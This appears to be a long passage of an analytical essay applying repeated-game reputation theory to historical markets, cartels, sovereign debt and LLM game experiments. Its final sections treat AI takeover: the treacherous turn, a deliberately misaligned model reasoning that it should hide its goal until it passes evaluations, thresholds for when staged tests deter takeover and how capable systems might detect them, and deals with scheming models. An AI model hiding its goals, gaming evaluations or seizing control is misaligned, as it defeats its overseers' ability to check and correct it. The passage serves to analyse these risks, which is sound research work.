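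The theory is coherent, but the Champagne fairs may be a poor example of it. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find that public courts enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and had appointed special wardens for the fairs by the 1170s. By the 1220s at the latest, the wardens held court throughout each fair, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods and impose fines or prison sentences. Foreign merchants could also use municipal courts, and competition between the courts gave judges a reason to be impartial.

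However, the counts and their wardens used exclusion against people outside their territory. In 1242–3, when Piacenzans robbed Italian merchants on their way to Champagne, the count threatened to ban all merchants from Piacenza unless the victims received compensation. In the 1280s, the wardens threatened to exclude everyone from Artois because a toll-keeper there had imprisoned a merchant travelling to the fairs. These disputes were about safe travel, not broken contracts, but they show a ruler threatening to cut off future trade with people his courts had no power over.

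### What a good record is worth online

Historians can't tell how a trader with a good reputation would have fared without it. Researchers can test this on an auction site by selling the same goods under different names. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his usual name, by 8.1 per cent of the selling price.

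A premium of that size can deter a seller from cheating one buyer. A seller who takes 100 for postcards and never sends them gains at most 100. If he then has to start again as a newcomer, he loses about 8.1 on every later sale of the same value. Without discounting the future, 13 such sales outweigh the gain. But if he can take 100 orders before anyone complains, he needs more than 1,200 later sales to make honesty worthwhile.

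In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared new sellers with and without negative feedback. One or two negative ratings had no effect on prices, even though these sellers had few positive ratings to offset them. This may be because buyers already distrust all newcomers. The lower prices newcomers receive would then work like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model.

Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu followed eBay sellers over time in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010). When a seller received his first negative rating, his weekly sales went from growing by 5 per cent to shrinking by 8 per cent. Sellers also received more negative feedback than usual just before they left the site, as the theory predicts for sellers who know they are about to stop. But some may have left because of negative ratings they received through bad luck, and we can't distinguish the two explanations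 from feedback alone.

### Leaving with the deposits

Operators of illegal online markets, known as darknet markets, can take far more at once than an eBay seller can, because buyers usually leave their payment with the operator until the goods arrive. In an exit scam, the operator closes the site and keeps the money.

Suppose a market charges a 4 per cent commission and holds each payment for two weeks. It then always holds two weeks of sales, which equals 50 weeks of commission. If the operator sees a 2 per cent chance each week that the police will close the site, he expects only about 49 more weeks of commission, so he would make more by leaving with the deposits. This ignores running costs, which make leaving more attractive, and the danger of angering thousands of criminals, which makes it less attractive.

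The darknet market Evolution opened in January 2014 and grew quickly after police closed a large rival, Silk Road 2.0, that November. It disappeared in March 2015 with bitcoin that press reports valued at about $12 million. In March 2019, another leading site, Dream Market, announced that it would close, and many of its users moved to Wall Street Market. According to US prosecutors, the operators of Wall Street Market took about $11 million that April, after nearly three years in business. German police arrested the three alleged operators within days.

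In both cases, a rival's closure probably increased the deposits, and the closure of Silk Road 2.0 also reminded operators that their own markets might not last long. Both effects fit the calculation. But outsiders can't see how much commission an operator expected to earn, and two cases chosen because they ended in theft can't show how often large deposits lead to theft. Agora, a leading market in 2015, told its users to withdraw their money before it closed that August.

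Legal businesses can fail in the same way. The Turkish cryptocurrency exchange Thodex had operated for about four years when it stopped trading in April 2021 and its founder fled to Albania. Estimates of its customers' losses range from tens of millions of dollars to $2 billion.

Some darknet markets reduce the risk that the operator will steal users' payments. The buyer, the seller and the operator each hold a digital key, and releasing a payment requires two of the three. The operator can't take the money alone, so users no longer have to rely on his interest in future commission to deter him.

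### How cartels end

Cartels can't enforce their agreements in court, so they are a good place to look for cooperation that depends on future profits. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a survey of earlier research, Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow report that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year or so and others survive for decades.

Cheating destroys some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow find that new competitors and disagreements over how to adapt to changing conditions are bigger problems. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), they studied recent international cartels and separated those that competition authorities ended from those that broke up on their own. Changes in firms' own discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, as the theory predicts, but changes in market interest rates did not.

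Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up on their own. This fits Farrell and Maskin's point that a penance that benefits the victim is easier to sustain than a punishment that hurts everyone. It doesn't prove that retaliation is harmful, since members may retaliate only when a cartel is already in trouble. Retaliation can also follow bad luck rather than cheating, as in Green and Porter's model.

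Most of what economists know about modern cartels comes from those that authorities discovered. Undetected cartels may be more stable than those in the data, or they may have broken up too quickly to attract attention. Authorities also offer immunity to the first member that confesses, which gives each firm another way to profit from betraying the others.

### Governments that default

Bulow and Rogoff argued that losing access to loans can't by itself make a small country repay if the country can still save abroad. Whether defaulters do lose access is a separate, historical question. Michael Tomz, in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), examined three centuries of lending to governments. He found that lenders charged new borrowers more than established ones and lowered the premium as they repaid. Lenders also considered circumstances, so a country that kept paying through a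 depression, as Argentina did in the 1930s, gave stronger evidence of its reliability than one that paid in good times.

Some later studies found that the penalty for default was short-lived. Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza reported in 2009 that its effect on borrowing costs faded within a few years. Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch thought such studies missed an important difference between defaults, which was how much creditors lost. In *Sovereign Defaults: The Price of Haircuts* (2013), they calculated these losses in 180 debt restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. Countries that imposed larger losses later paid higher interest and stayed out of the credit markets for longer.

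Lenders therefore seem to remember how badly a government treated them. But a government that imposes heavy losses may also have a weaker economy, and researchers can only partly adjust for that. The higher costs also don't show that other governments repay to avoid them, because courts can pressure debtors too. In 2012, a US judge barred Argentina from paying the creditors who had accepted its restructuring unless it also paid those who had refused. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled with most of the remaining creditors in 2016.

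### Does backing down invite challenges?

Governments have often fought over minor interests because they feared that backing down would encourage other opponents, as the chain store fears in Selten's game. Some political scientists think this fear is mostly mistaken.

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War, Jonathan Mercer argues that people tend to attribute an adversary's retreat to its situation rather than its character, so a state that backs down rarely gets a reputation for weakness among its enemies. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argues that leaders judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests. For example, Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass between 1958 and 1961, yet American and British leaders kept taking his threats seriously.

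In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo use statistical data on international disputes and find that countries that had backed down were more likely to be challenged later. They also argue that studying what leaders say during a crisis is a poor way to detect the effect of reputation. If a country is known to stand firm, others may never challenge it. Those that do have already taken its record into account, so their leaders may talk mainly about the military balance and what is at stake.

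In Kreps and Wilson's model, most firms never challenge the chain store, so a study of fights alone would miss most of the effect of its reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo avoid this problem by including countries that nobody challenged. But their approach can't fully rule out that some countries both back down and attract challenges because they are weak in ways the data don't measure.

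## Experiments with AI systems in repeated games

Researchers can run the same AI system twice and change only how long the game may last or who hears what the system did. Most recent experiments use large language models, programs trained to continue text. The model receives the rules and the history of play in a written prompt, then replies with its move.

Elif Akata and colleagues ran one of the first such studies, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored well in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, but if its partner defected once and then cooperated, GPT-4 kept defecting to the end. It forgave more readily when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do. It also criticized earlier studies for running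 too few rounds and not checking whether the models understood the rules.

### Shortening the future

If a model cooperates to protect future payoffs, it should defect when the game will probably end soon. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* by entering models in tournaments like Axelrod's. Two copies of each model played against two copies each of ten classic strategies, and strategies that scored well became more common over five phases. The payoffs were Axelrod's, so g = 1, l = 1/2, and steady cooperation requires δ ≥ 1/2. Each prompt contained the payoffs, the moves so far, the chance that the match would end after any round, and an instruction to maximize total score.

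| Chance that the match ends after each round | δ | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o-mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | Yes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | Yes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | No | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini behaved much as a maximizer would. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated most when it had the least to gain, and it died out by the third phase. In one explanation of its choice, it cited the 75 per cent chance that the match would end, but cooperated to build trust in case the match continued.

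Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and a model's cooperation rate depends partly on its opponents. But neither fact can explain why Gemini's cooperation rate fell to 2 per cent, because it almost always defected in the opening round of the short matches, before it had seen its opponent do anything.

The models wrote a reason for each of their nearly 32,000 moves, and two other language models classified a sample of these reasons. When the match had a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in 63 per cent of the sampled moves where it mentioned how long the match might last and 82 per cent of those where it didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning affects the decisions. That may be right, but a model might also mention the match's length because it is already inclined to defect. Changing the reasoning and seeing whether the move changed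 would be a better test.

In a further tournament, three models played one another, a Bayesian program and a random player in matches that had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. The models cooperated in over 90 per cent of moves but reacted differently to defection. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63 per cent of the time after a partner had exploited it and 40 per cent of the time after mutual defection. If those rates held, a player who always defected against it would average about 1.03 a round, compared with 0.97 for one who always cooperated. The constant defector would average only 0.47 against GPT-4o-mini and 0.28 against Gemini. A maximizer would therefore have had little reason to protect its reputation with Claude 3 Haiku, although the model might have cooperated less with a defector in a longer match.

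A longer expected game doesn't always bring more cooperation. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the chance of another round in a trust game from 0.70 to 0.95. Most models' earnings peaked at about 0.925, where their cooperation rates were also near their highest. Above that, some models did better and others worse.

### When the last round is known

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models over 7,668 ten-round sequences. Some models cooperated to the end and wrote about fairness even in round ten, when human players cooperate only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Others built up trust and then defected in the last round, as a maximizer imitating tit-for-tat would. A third group defected throughout, regardless of what the opponent did.

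Defecting in the last round requires only the first step of backward induction. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a Mixtral agent defected in the last round of a three-round game, although its partner had cooperated in both earlier rounds. The agent explained that there were no future rounds to consider. In the ten-round, three-player games of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large agents collapsed in the final rounds.

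Models can also respond to the type of game without working out what it implies. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. Smaller models did not respond to this difference. But when the prompt pointed out the final round, the larger model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. The study concludes that this model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and was not reasoning backward from the final round.

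A mistake in the prompt can make such results meaningless. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated in about 90% of their moves through all 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The first version of the paper treated this as a departure from backward induction. A later correction explained that the prompts did not give the number of rounds, so the models could not reason backward from a known last round.

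### Taking away the record

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of reputation. Nine agents play a donation game for 36 rounds. In each round, one agent can give up 1 so that another receives 5. The same two agents never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. But each agent alternates between giving and receiving, and others can refuse to give to someone who has refused before. An agent that gives therefore loses 1 now but protects the 5 it hopes to receive on its next turn, so giving is worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least 1/5.

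This works only if later donors know what an agent did. In one version of the game, only the recipient finds out. In the other, the recipient posts a public, possibly false, message about the donor. The table shows how often agents gave. The game has no announced end except in the fourth column, and δ is 0.99 except in the last column.

| Model | No messages | Messages | Messages, known last round | Messages, δ = 0.1 |
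|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |

DeepSeek with reasoning on and o4-mini follow the theory almost exactly. They give when a refusal would become public and enough future interaction is at stake, and otherwise they hardly give at all. GPT-4o mini gives almost regardless of the incentives, except when nobody will learn of its choice.

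The prompts explain part of this pattern. Zhu and colleagues told every agent that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that its only aim was to maximize its own discounted payoff. When they allowed messages, they told agents that the messages were permanent and might affect how others treated the donor. In the main runs they also seem to have advised agents on how to reason, suggesting backward induction if the game had a last round. An agent that refuses to give in such a game may be following instructions. When Zhu and colleagues removed the advice from the open-ended game, o4-mini and DeepSeek with reasoning on gave every time, so the advice wasn't what made them cooperate. This test didn't cover the games with a known end.

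Zhu and colleagues also built a market around the product-choice game, with six sellers and six buyers. With DeepSeek's reasoning on, sellers chose high quality 11 per cent of the time without public reviews and 99 per cent with them. Purchases of the custom product rose from 8 to 95 per cent. The o4-mini sellers already chose high quality 82 per cent of the time without reviews, so adding reviews hardly changed their behaviour. But buyers trusted the sellers more when there were reviews, and custom purchases rose from 27 to 72 per cent.

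Lies did less damage than in Vanderschraaf's simulations. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the liars because they compared the messages with their own experience, which Vanderschraaf's Humeans did not do. The messages were unreliable even without the liars. One Qwen agent denounced a donor who had just given to it, and a Gemini agent thanked a donor who had refused to give.

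### Does more reasoning help?

Zhu and colleagues note that Piedrahita and others (2025) found reasoning models less cooperative in public-goods games. Their own results suggest that reasoning makes a model more responsive to incentives, which can increase or decrease cooperation. The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning on and off. At δ = 0.1, where players earn more by not cooperating, reasoning lowers giving from 27 per cent to none. In an open-ended prisoner's dilemma with public messages and δ = 0.99, it raises cooperation from 68 to 100 per cent. But Kimi-K2, which Zhu and colleagues class as a reasoning model, still gave half the time at δ = 0.1.

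The type of reasoning matters too. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play each other in a prisoner's dilemma with g = 2/3 and l = 5/3. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Kang told the agents to expect a partner who would probably cooperate, answer a defection with three rounds of defection and then forgive. Defecting on such a partner gains 2/3 once and loses at least 1 in each of the next three rounds. Even at δ = 0.75, that loss is worth 1.73, so a maximizer would cooperate.

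Kang compared three ways of choosing a move.

1. The model chose immediately, with its usual reasoning switched off. In rounds 190 to 200, the two players never both cooperated.
2. The model first predicted its partner's next move and then chose its own, a method taken from Akata and colleagues. This made no difference. Whatever the partner is about to do, defecting pays more in that round.
3. The model inferred its partner's strategy, and the agent then simulated how several strategies of its own would fare against it and followed the best. Both players cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time.

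When the players had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations, the third method still produced cooperation 73 per cent of the time, compared with 0 and 15 per cent for the others.

This is good evidence that reputation can influence an agent only if the agent considers more than the current round. It is weaker evidence about Qwen, because the third method builds in the comparison of long-run payoffs that defines a maximizer, and Kang had already told the agents which cooperative strategy to expect. The first method also doesn't show how Qwen would play with its ordinary reasoning switched on.

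### Prices that rise without an agreement

The same questions came up with pricing algorithms before language models. In a 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Each algorithm kept updating its estimate of each price's long-run profit, given the last prices charged, and sometimes tried a random price to learn more. The algorithms learned to charge well above the competitive price, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude.

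High prices could mean that the algorithms are deterring each other from undercutting, or just that they haven't learned that undercutting pays. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its own price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level. The retaliation usually made the initial cut unprofitable, as in a cartel that relies on the threat of a price war.

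Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin doubt that this explains every case, arguing that learning algorithms can appear to collude because they explore too little. Kang notes that Stephanie Assad and colleagues found evidence outside the laboratory, linking algorithmic pricing to higher margins in concentrated German petrol markets. However, researchers cannot make a petrol station cut its price to test how its neighbour responds.

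In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in a repeated game. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) applied a forced-deviation test to a language-model agent. Each player chooses a quantity, and the cooperative level is 3.75. In round 6, the experimenters set the opponent's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable reply to a player who stays at 3.75. The agent responded with 5. When they reduced the opponent's quantity to 2.5 in the next round, the agent returned to 3.75. Near the end, the agent stopped holding back on its own, choosing 4.5 in round 9 and its exact best reply in the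 final round. A maximizer whose restraint depended on future rounds would make this last change, while an agent cooperating out of habit would not.

In one of Kang's games, two firms take turns offering promotions and punish a departure from the pattern with two rounds of very low prices. In the late rounds, the players always kept to the pattern if they simulated the future and never did otherwise. But Kang had described the pattern to them beforehand, so they had something close to an agreement.

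### Other reasons a model might cooperate

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games in the social sciences, so language models' training data certainly includes discussions of it. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that an uncertain ending makes memorized answers much less useful. That is true of exact moves, but textbooks also teach the general lesson that people should cooperate when the future is long. A model could produce most of the results in the first table by applying this lesson without comparing any payoffs. Changing g would be a harder test. With δ = 0.75, a maximizer can cooperate at g = 1 but not at g = 4, so a model that based its choice only on the chance of another round would get one of the two cases wrong.

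Models may also recognize that they are in an experiment. Zhu and colleagues call one game a prisoner's dilemma in their prompts. A model that has learned how researchers expect a rational player to behave can act that way in the experiment, but it might act differently when handling a customer's money. Cooperative models raise the same doubt, because companies train them to be helpful and agreeable.

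A model also may not value the points described in its prompt. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 96 per cent of its moves in the shortest matches, although the prompt told it to maximize its score, so it was either bad at maximizing or doing something else. DeepSeek's play fits the theory much better, but Zhu and colleagues had assigned it the role of a self-interested maximizer. Their results show that it can play this role well, which is useful to know about an agent that a company will instruct to maximize profit, but not what it would do without the instruction.

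The models with the most detailed results are also well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, and the stakes in their games were small and steady. In the matrix games, defecting gained a player the same amount in the last hundred rounds as in the first, so no model had to choose between a long good record and one prize worth more than everything the record could bring. Zhu and colleagues' investment game comes a little closer to posing that choice, because the players' wealth, and therefore the amount at risk, can grow, but the stakes grew gradually instead of jumping in one late round. In this game, one player invests, the experimenters triple the money, and the other player decides how much to return. DeepSeek agents with reasoning on invested an average of 70 per cent of their resources with public messages and nothing without them.

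Software agents can sometimes cooperate without relying on reputation. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) let learning agents propose actions and then decide whether to commit to them. If every agent commits, the system carries out the proposals and no agent can back out. This mechanism makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

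## One-shot encounters between powerful AI systems

An AI system that took lasting control of a country would no longer need anyone's trust, like the Foole's heir once he is king. Two powerful systems that permanently divided a resource between them would also have no later round. Reputation may therefore matter least where the stakes are highest, because the largest prizes often free the winner from needing others.

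### Good behaviour while weak

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called it the treacherous turn. An AI system whose goals conflict with human goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or change it. Once people can no longer stop it, it acts on its real goals without warning.

The theory of repeated games predicts that any patient maximizer will behave well while it is weak, so its good conduct then is weak evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. Suppose developers think a system is equally likely to have good goals or to be a maximizer with bad ones, and they watch it complete 1,000 tasks without misbehaving. If a bad system would have been patient enough to behave just as well, the probability that this one has good goals is still 50 per cent. If a bad system would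 have been careless or impatient enough to have a one-in-a-thousand chance of misbehaving on each task, the probability rises to 73 per cent.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of its model Claude, one with goals its developers would not want. During testing, the model reasoned that it should hide its goal until it had passed every evaluation. The experiment shows that a model can reason this way, but not that ordinary training would produce such a model.

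### Is there really a last round?

Power may come gradually, and several systems may share it, in which case ordinary reputation still works. A system that gains power a little at a time can be stopped at each step, and if ten systems are about equally strong, one that attacks has to face the other nine. But a system that expects its chances to improve has a reason to wait, as the earlier calculation with a rising chance of success showed, and the ten systems might act together.

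Gradual growth in one side's power can itself cause a conflict. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between people and AI systems in which each side is equally likely to win and the fighting would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Their example can be extended to a case where one side is growing stronger.

1. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting today, so both would prefer an even division.
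2. Suppose the AI side's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year. It could then expect 72 per cent from fighting, so it would refuse any division that left people more than 28 per cent.
3. People can foresee this. Leaving aside what they would earn in the meantime, they do better by fighting now for an expected 40 per cent.

The AI side could prevent the war if it could bind itself not to use its future strength. Its good record can't substitute for that commitment, because the record comes from the time when it was weak.

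Third parties may also be watching. Two systems that divide a resource once may each have to deal with a dozen others afterwards, and a system that cheats in the division could lose all of those partners. This is a strong reason for restraint as long as the onlookers keep enough power to matter, which they do unless one system wins a complete victory. The onlookers also have to work out who cheated, which could be hard if each system accuses the other.

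A system may be unsure whether an opportunity to take over is real or a test. In the earlier example, cooperation was worth 20 and a successful takeover 1,000. If a real opportunity is certain to succeed and a system caught in a test gets nothing, attacking is worthwhile only if more than 2 per cent of apparent opportunities are real. To deter it, developers would therefore have to stage at least 49 tests for every real opportunity. If real opportunities succeed only one time in ten, four tests per real opportunity are enough.

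Such tests might be feasible, since they can take little effort to stage. But a test deters only a system that can't recognize it, and more capable systems will probably be better at spotting tests. Developers can build a fake computer network with a convincing security hole, but they would find it much harder to fake the months of events that would surround a real chance to take over a country.

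### Inherited and erased reputations

A person's memory, track record and goals usually stay together, but an AI developer can separate them by running many copies of a model, erasing their memory, retraining them or replacing them with a successor.

Reputation can be more effective when a model runs as many copies. Suppose one user in 10,000 would expose a particular lie. A person who told it once would almost certainly get away with it. But copies of a model tend to respond to the same situation in the same way, so a model that tells the lie once will probably tell it whenever the situation comes up. If it tells the lie in 50,000 conversations, the chance that somebody exposes it is over 99 per cent.

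Reputation protects people only in situations that come up often, and a real chance for an AI system to seize control may come up only once. Copies of an AI system may also conspire more easily than people do. Salib and Goldstein point out that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker, so none of them has to fear that another will confess to save itself.

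The prospect of a successor gives a system a less reliable reason to protect its reputation. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a misaligned system that hides its goals but is too weak to have more than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. The system expects a more capable model to replace it. That successor might happen to share its goals, reward it for past help, or have goals that the older system secretly gave it during training. Redwood Research thinks none of these is dependable. A system that cares only about itself gains nothing from a successor with similar goals, because the successor would care about its own future.

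A system that expects retraining or replacement is in much the same position as Gauthier's farmer before she moves to Florida. If that expectation lowers the value of its future from 20 to 5, a takeover worth 1,000 becomes attractive at a 0.5 per cent chance of success instead of 2 per cent. The threat of replacement can make a weak system more willing to gamble. Bostrom describes the opposite case, in which a system doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its developers to give the next system similar goals.

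People can also trust a successor too much. A new model may inherit the old one's name and good record without the goals that produced that record, much as a firm can change owners without its customers noticing. Only the developer is certain to have been there both before and after the change.

### Trading instead of fighting

Salib and Goldstein propose a legal way to create the missing rounds. They would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Without these rights, they argue, people and a misaligned system of roughly human ability would be in this position:

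| | Other ignores | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignore** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

On the scale used here, this is a prisoner's dilemma with g = 1 and l = 1/2, the same payoffs as in Axelrod's tournaments. But it has only one round, because each side attacks to disable the other permanently. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

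Courts can enforce small contracts. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking a peaceful partner. They conclude that both sides will prefer to keep trading, provided the series of trades has no known end.

Their calculation leaves out discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the parties are patient enough. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1−δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. Below that value, no number of trades is enough. If the two sides trade once a day, they can tolerate about a 20 per cent chance each year that the relationship will end, but only 3 per cent if they trade once a week. Only future trades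 matter, because a maximizer gives no weight to the thousands it has already made. The model also keeps the prize at 5,000, even though trade makes both sides richer and would give an attacker more to seize.

The proposal also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have something to sell for a long time, even if AI systems become better at every task, because a system whose time is extremely valuable gains by leaving its less valuable work to people. They accept that this could change, for instance if people needed energy that the system could put to better use. The system could then do well without trading with people, just as the defaulting country could do well without its lenders by saving abroad.

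A system might trade peacefully, use the proceeds to become stronger, and attack when it no longer needs its partners. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger but reply that conflict would probably have come sooner if AI systems had no rights. At worst, they argue, rights delay the conflict, though the delay could make it harder for people to win. Their reply depends on their claim that conflict is nearly certain without rights.

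A court can punish an ordinary breach of contract. The punishment for an attack is the loss of trading partners and whatever damage they can still do to the attacker. Salib and Goldstein suggest increasing that damage with an off switch that works some of the time, or with a commitment in the form of an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if people lost control.

AI systems would also have to report how they use their computing power, since regulators would otherwise see their trades but not their preparations for an attack. People need a good reputation too, because the AI system has to believe that they won't abolish its rights once they have what they want. This matters because mutual attack is still an equilibrium after the change in the law.

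### Deals with a system that will soon be replaced

Redwood Research's proposal is for systems that may not be around for thousands of trades. A developer would offer to pay a possibly misaligned model for revealing its misalignment, pointing out security holes, or no longer sabotaging safety research. The money would go to a foundation that spends it on the model's behalf.

The developer can offer much less in such a deal while the model is weak. Suppose the model cares only about expected payoffs, and control of the future is worth 1,000 to it. With a 1 per cent chance of taking over, its best alternative to the deal is worth 10. If it thinks there is an even chance that the developer will pay, it would accept an offer above 20. With a 50 per cent chance of taking over, it would want more than 1,000, so it would refuse even an offer of everything. Redwood Research adds that very generous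 offers may be harder to believe. But a model that gets most of what it wants from a modest payment might accept a deal even when it is fairly powerful.

The developer is like the long-lived firm in the product-choice game, and each model is like a customer who buys once. A model that the developer cheats can't retaliate if it no longer exists or remembers nothing. But later models could refuse to deal if they learned about the broken promise, which gives the developer a reason to keep its promises. Redwood Research recommends building a good record now, partly by making some payments immediately.

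Unfortunately, the developer also controls what later models learn. *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have a lot of control over AI systems' memories and sensory inputs. A developer could invent a record of kept promises or leave out the broken ones. In the earlier research on firms that can erase their records, no reputation formed when customers knew that the firm was opportunistic. A model with wide access to the internet would be harder to fool, because the developer would have to fake a whole world convincingly instead of a single document.

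Delayed payment is another weakness. Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay in escrow until the transition to advanced AI is over and better tools can show whether the model kept its side of the deal. But by then the developer may not need any more deals, so its concern for its reputation will be weakest when the payment is due. Holding the money in an independent foundation works like a bond and partly solves this, but AI systems aren't legal persons and can't sue the trustees themselves. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon.

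It is also unclear who the other party is. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks which entity people would be negotiating with and over what period. By default, a model forgets the negotiation when it ends, while the developer keeps whatever the model revealed. Redwood Research suggests putting a summary of the deal into the model's later prompts, or training it on documents about the deal. But a model might agree to a deal in one conversation and fail to act on it in others.

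### One model, many conversations

A developer's concern for its reputation can also affect how it wants its model to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its model to have. One of its reasons for honesty is that Claude is "in an unusually repeated game" because it talks with so many people. A lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in Claude in all the others.

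Users can punish Claude's dishonesty by leaving, and Anthropic can punish it by retraining the model. Most conversations are private, but users can compare and publish them, so a lie that Claude tells often is likely to be discovered. The reputation belongs to the company and to a series of models that share a name. A single copy may have no future after its conversation ends, so it has a forward-looking reason to protect that reputation only if it cares about other copies and models or the people who rely on them.

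The repeated game gives a maximizer no reason to be honest when a lie is undetectable and unlikely to recur. But Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like one of the absolute limits it places on Claude's behaviour. It says that Claude should basically never lie directly, even to be polite, and doesn't ask Claude to work out whether each lie would be safe. If training succeeds, Claude would be closer to a commitment type than to a maximizer with a good reputation. The repeated game would then explain why Anthropic wanted Claude to be honest, but Claude's honesty would not depend on the game.

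The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar discipline for people in his 2016 essay "Integrity for consequentialists". An agent should choose the action with the best consequences, while pretending that choosing it would let everyone know it is the kind of agent that makes that choice. A system following this rule would evaluate a takeover as if its developers had known from the start that it would attempt one. They would never have given it the power to do so, so it refrains.

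Christiano's rule doesn't require the agent to expect that anyone will discover the particular act, but the case for following the rule is strongest when others can read the agent's character. They can then punish an agent with a bad character in advance by refusing to trust it. People often reveal their character unintentionally, and developers might be able to learn even more about an AI system by examining its inner workings. However, an agent that is already powerful and has hidden its intentions would do better to drop the pretence. The rule restrains such an agent only if it isn't a pure maximizer, which was also the difficulty with Gauthier's constrained maximizer.

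### Programs that read each other's code

Two AI systems may be able to cooperate in a single round if they can read each other's code before they act. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

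The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it get 1 each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 0. But a single extra space in one copy would make both defect.

Two other designs avoid this problem. One cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that the proof exists. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes it true.

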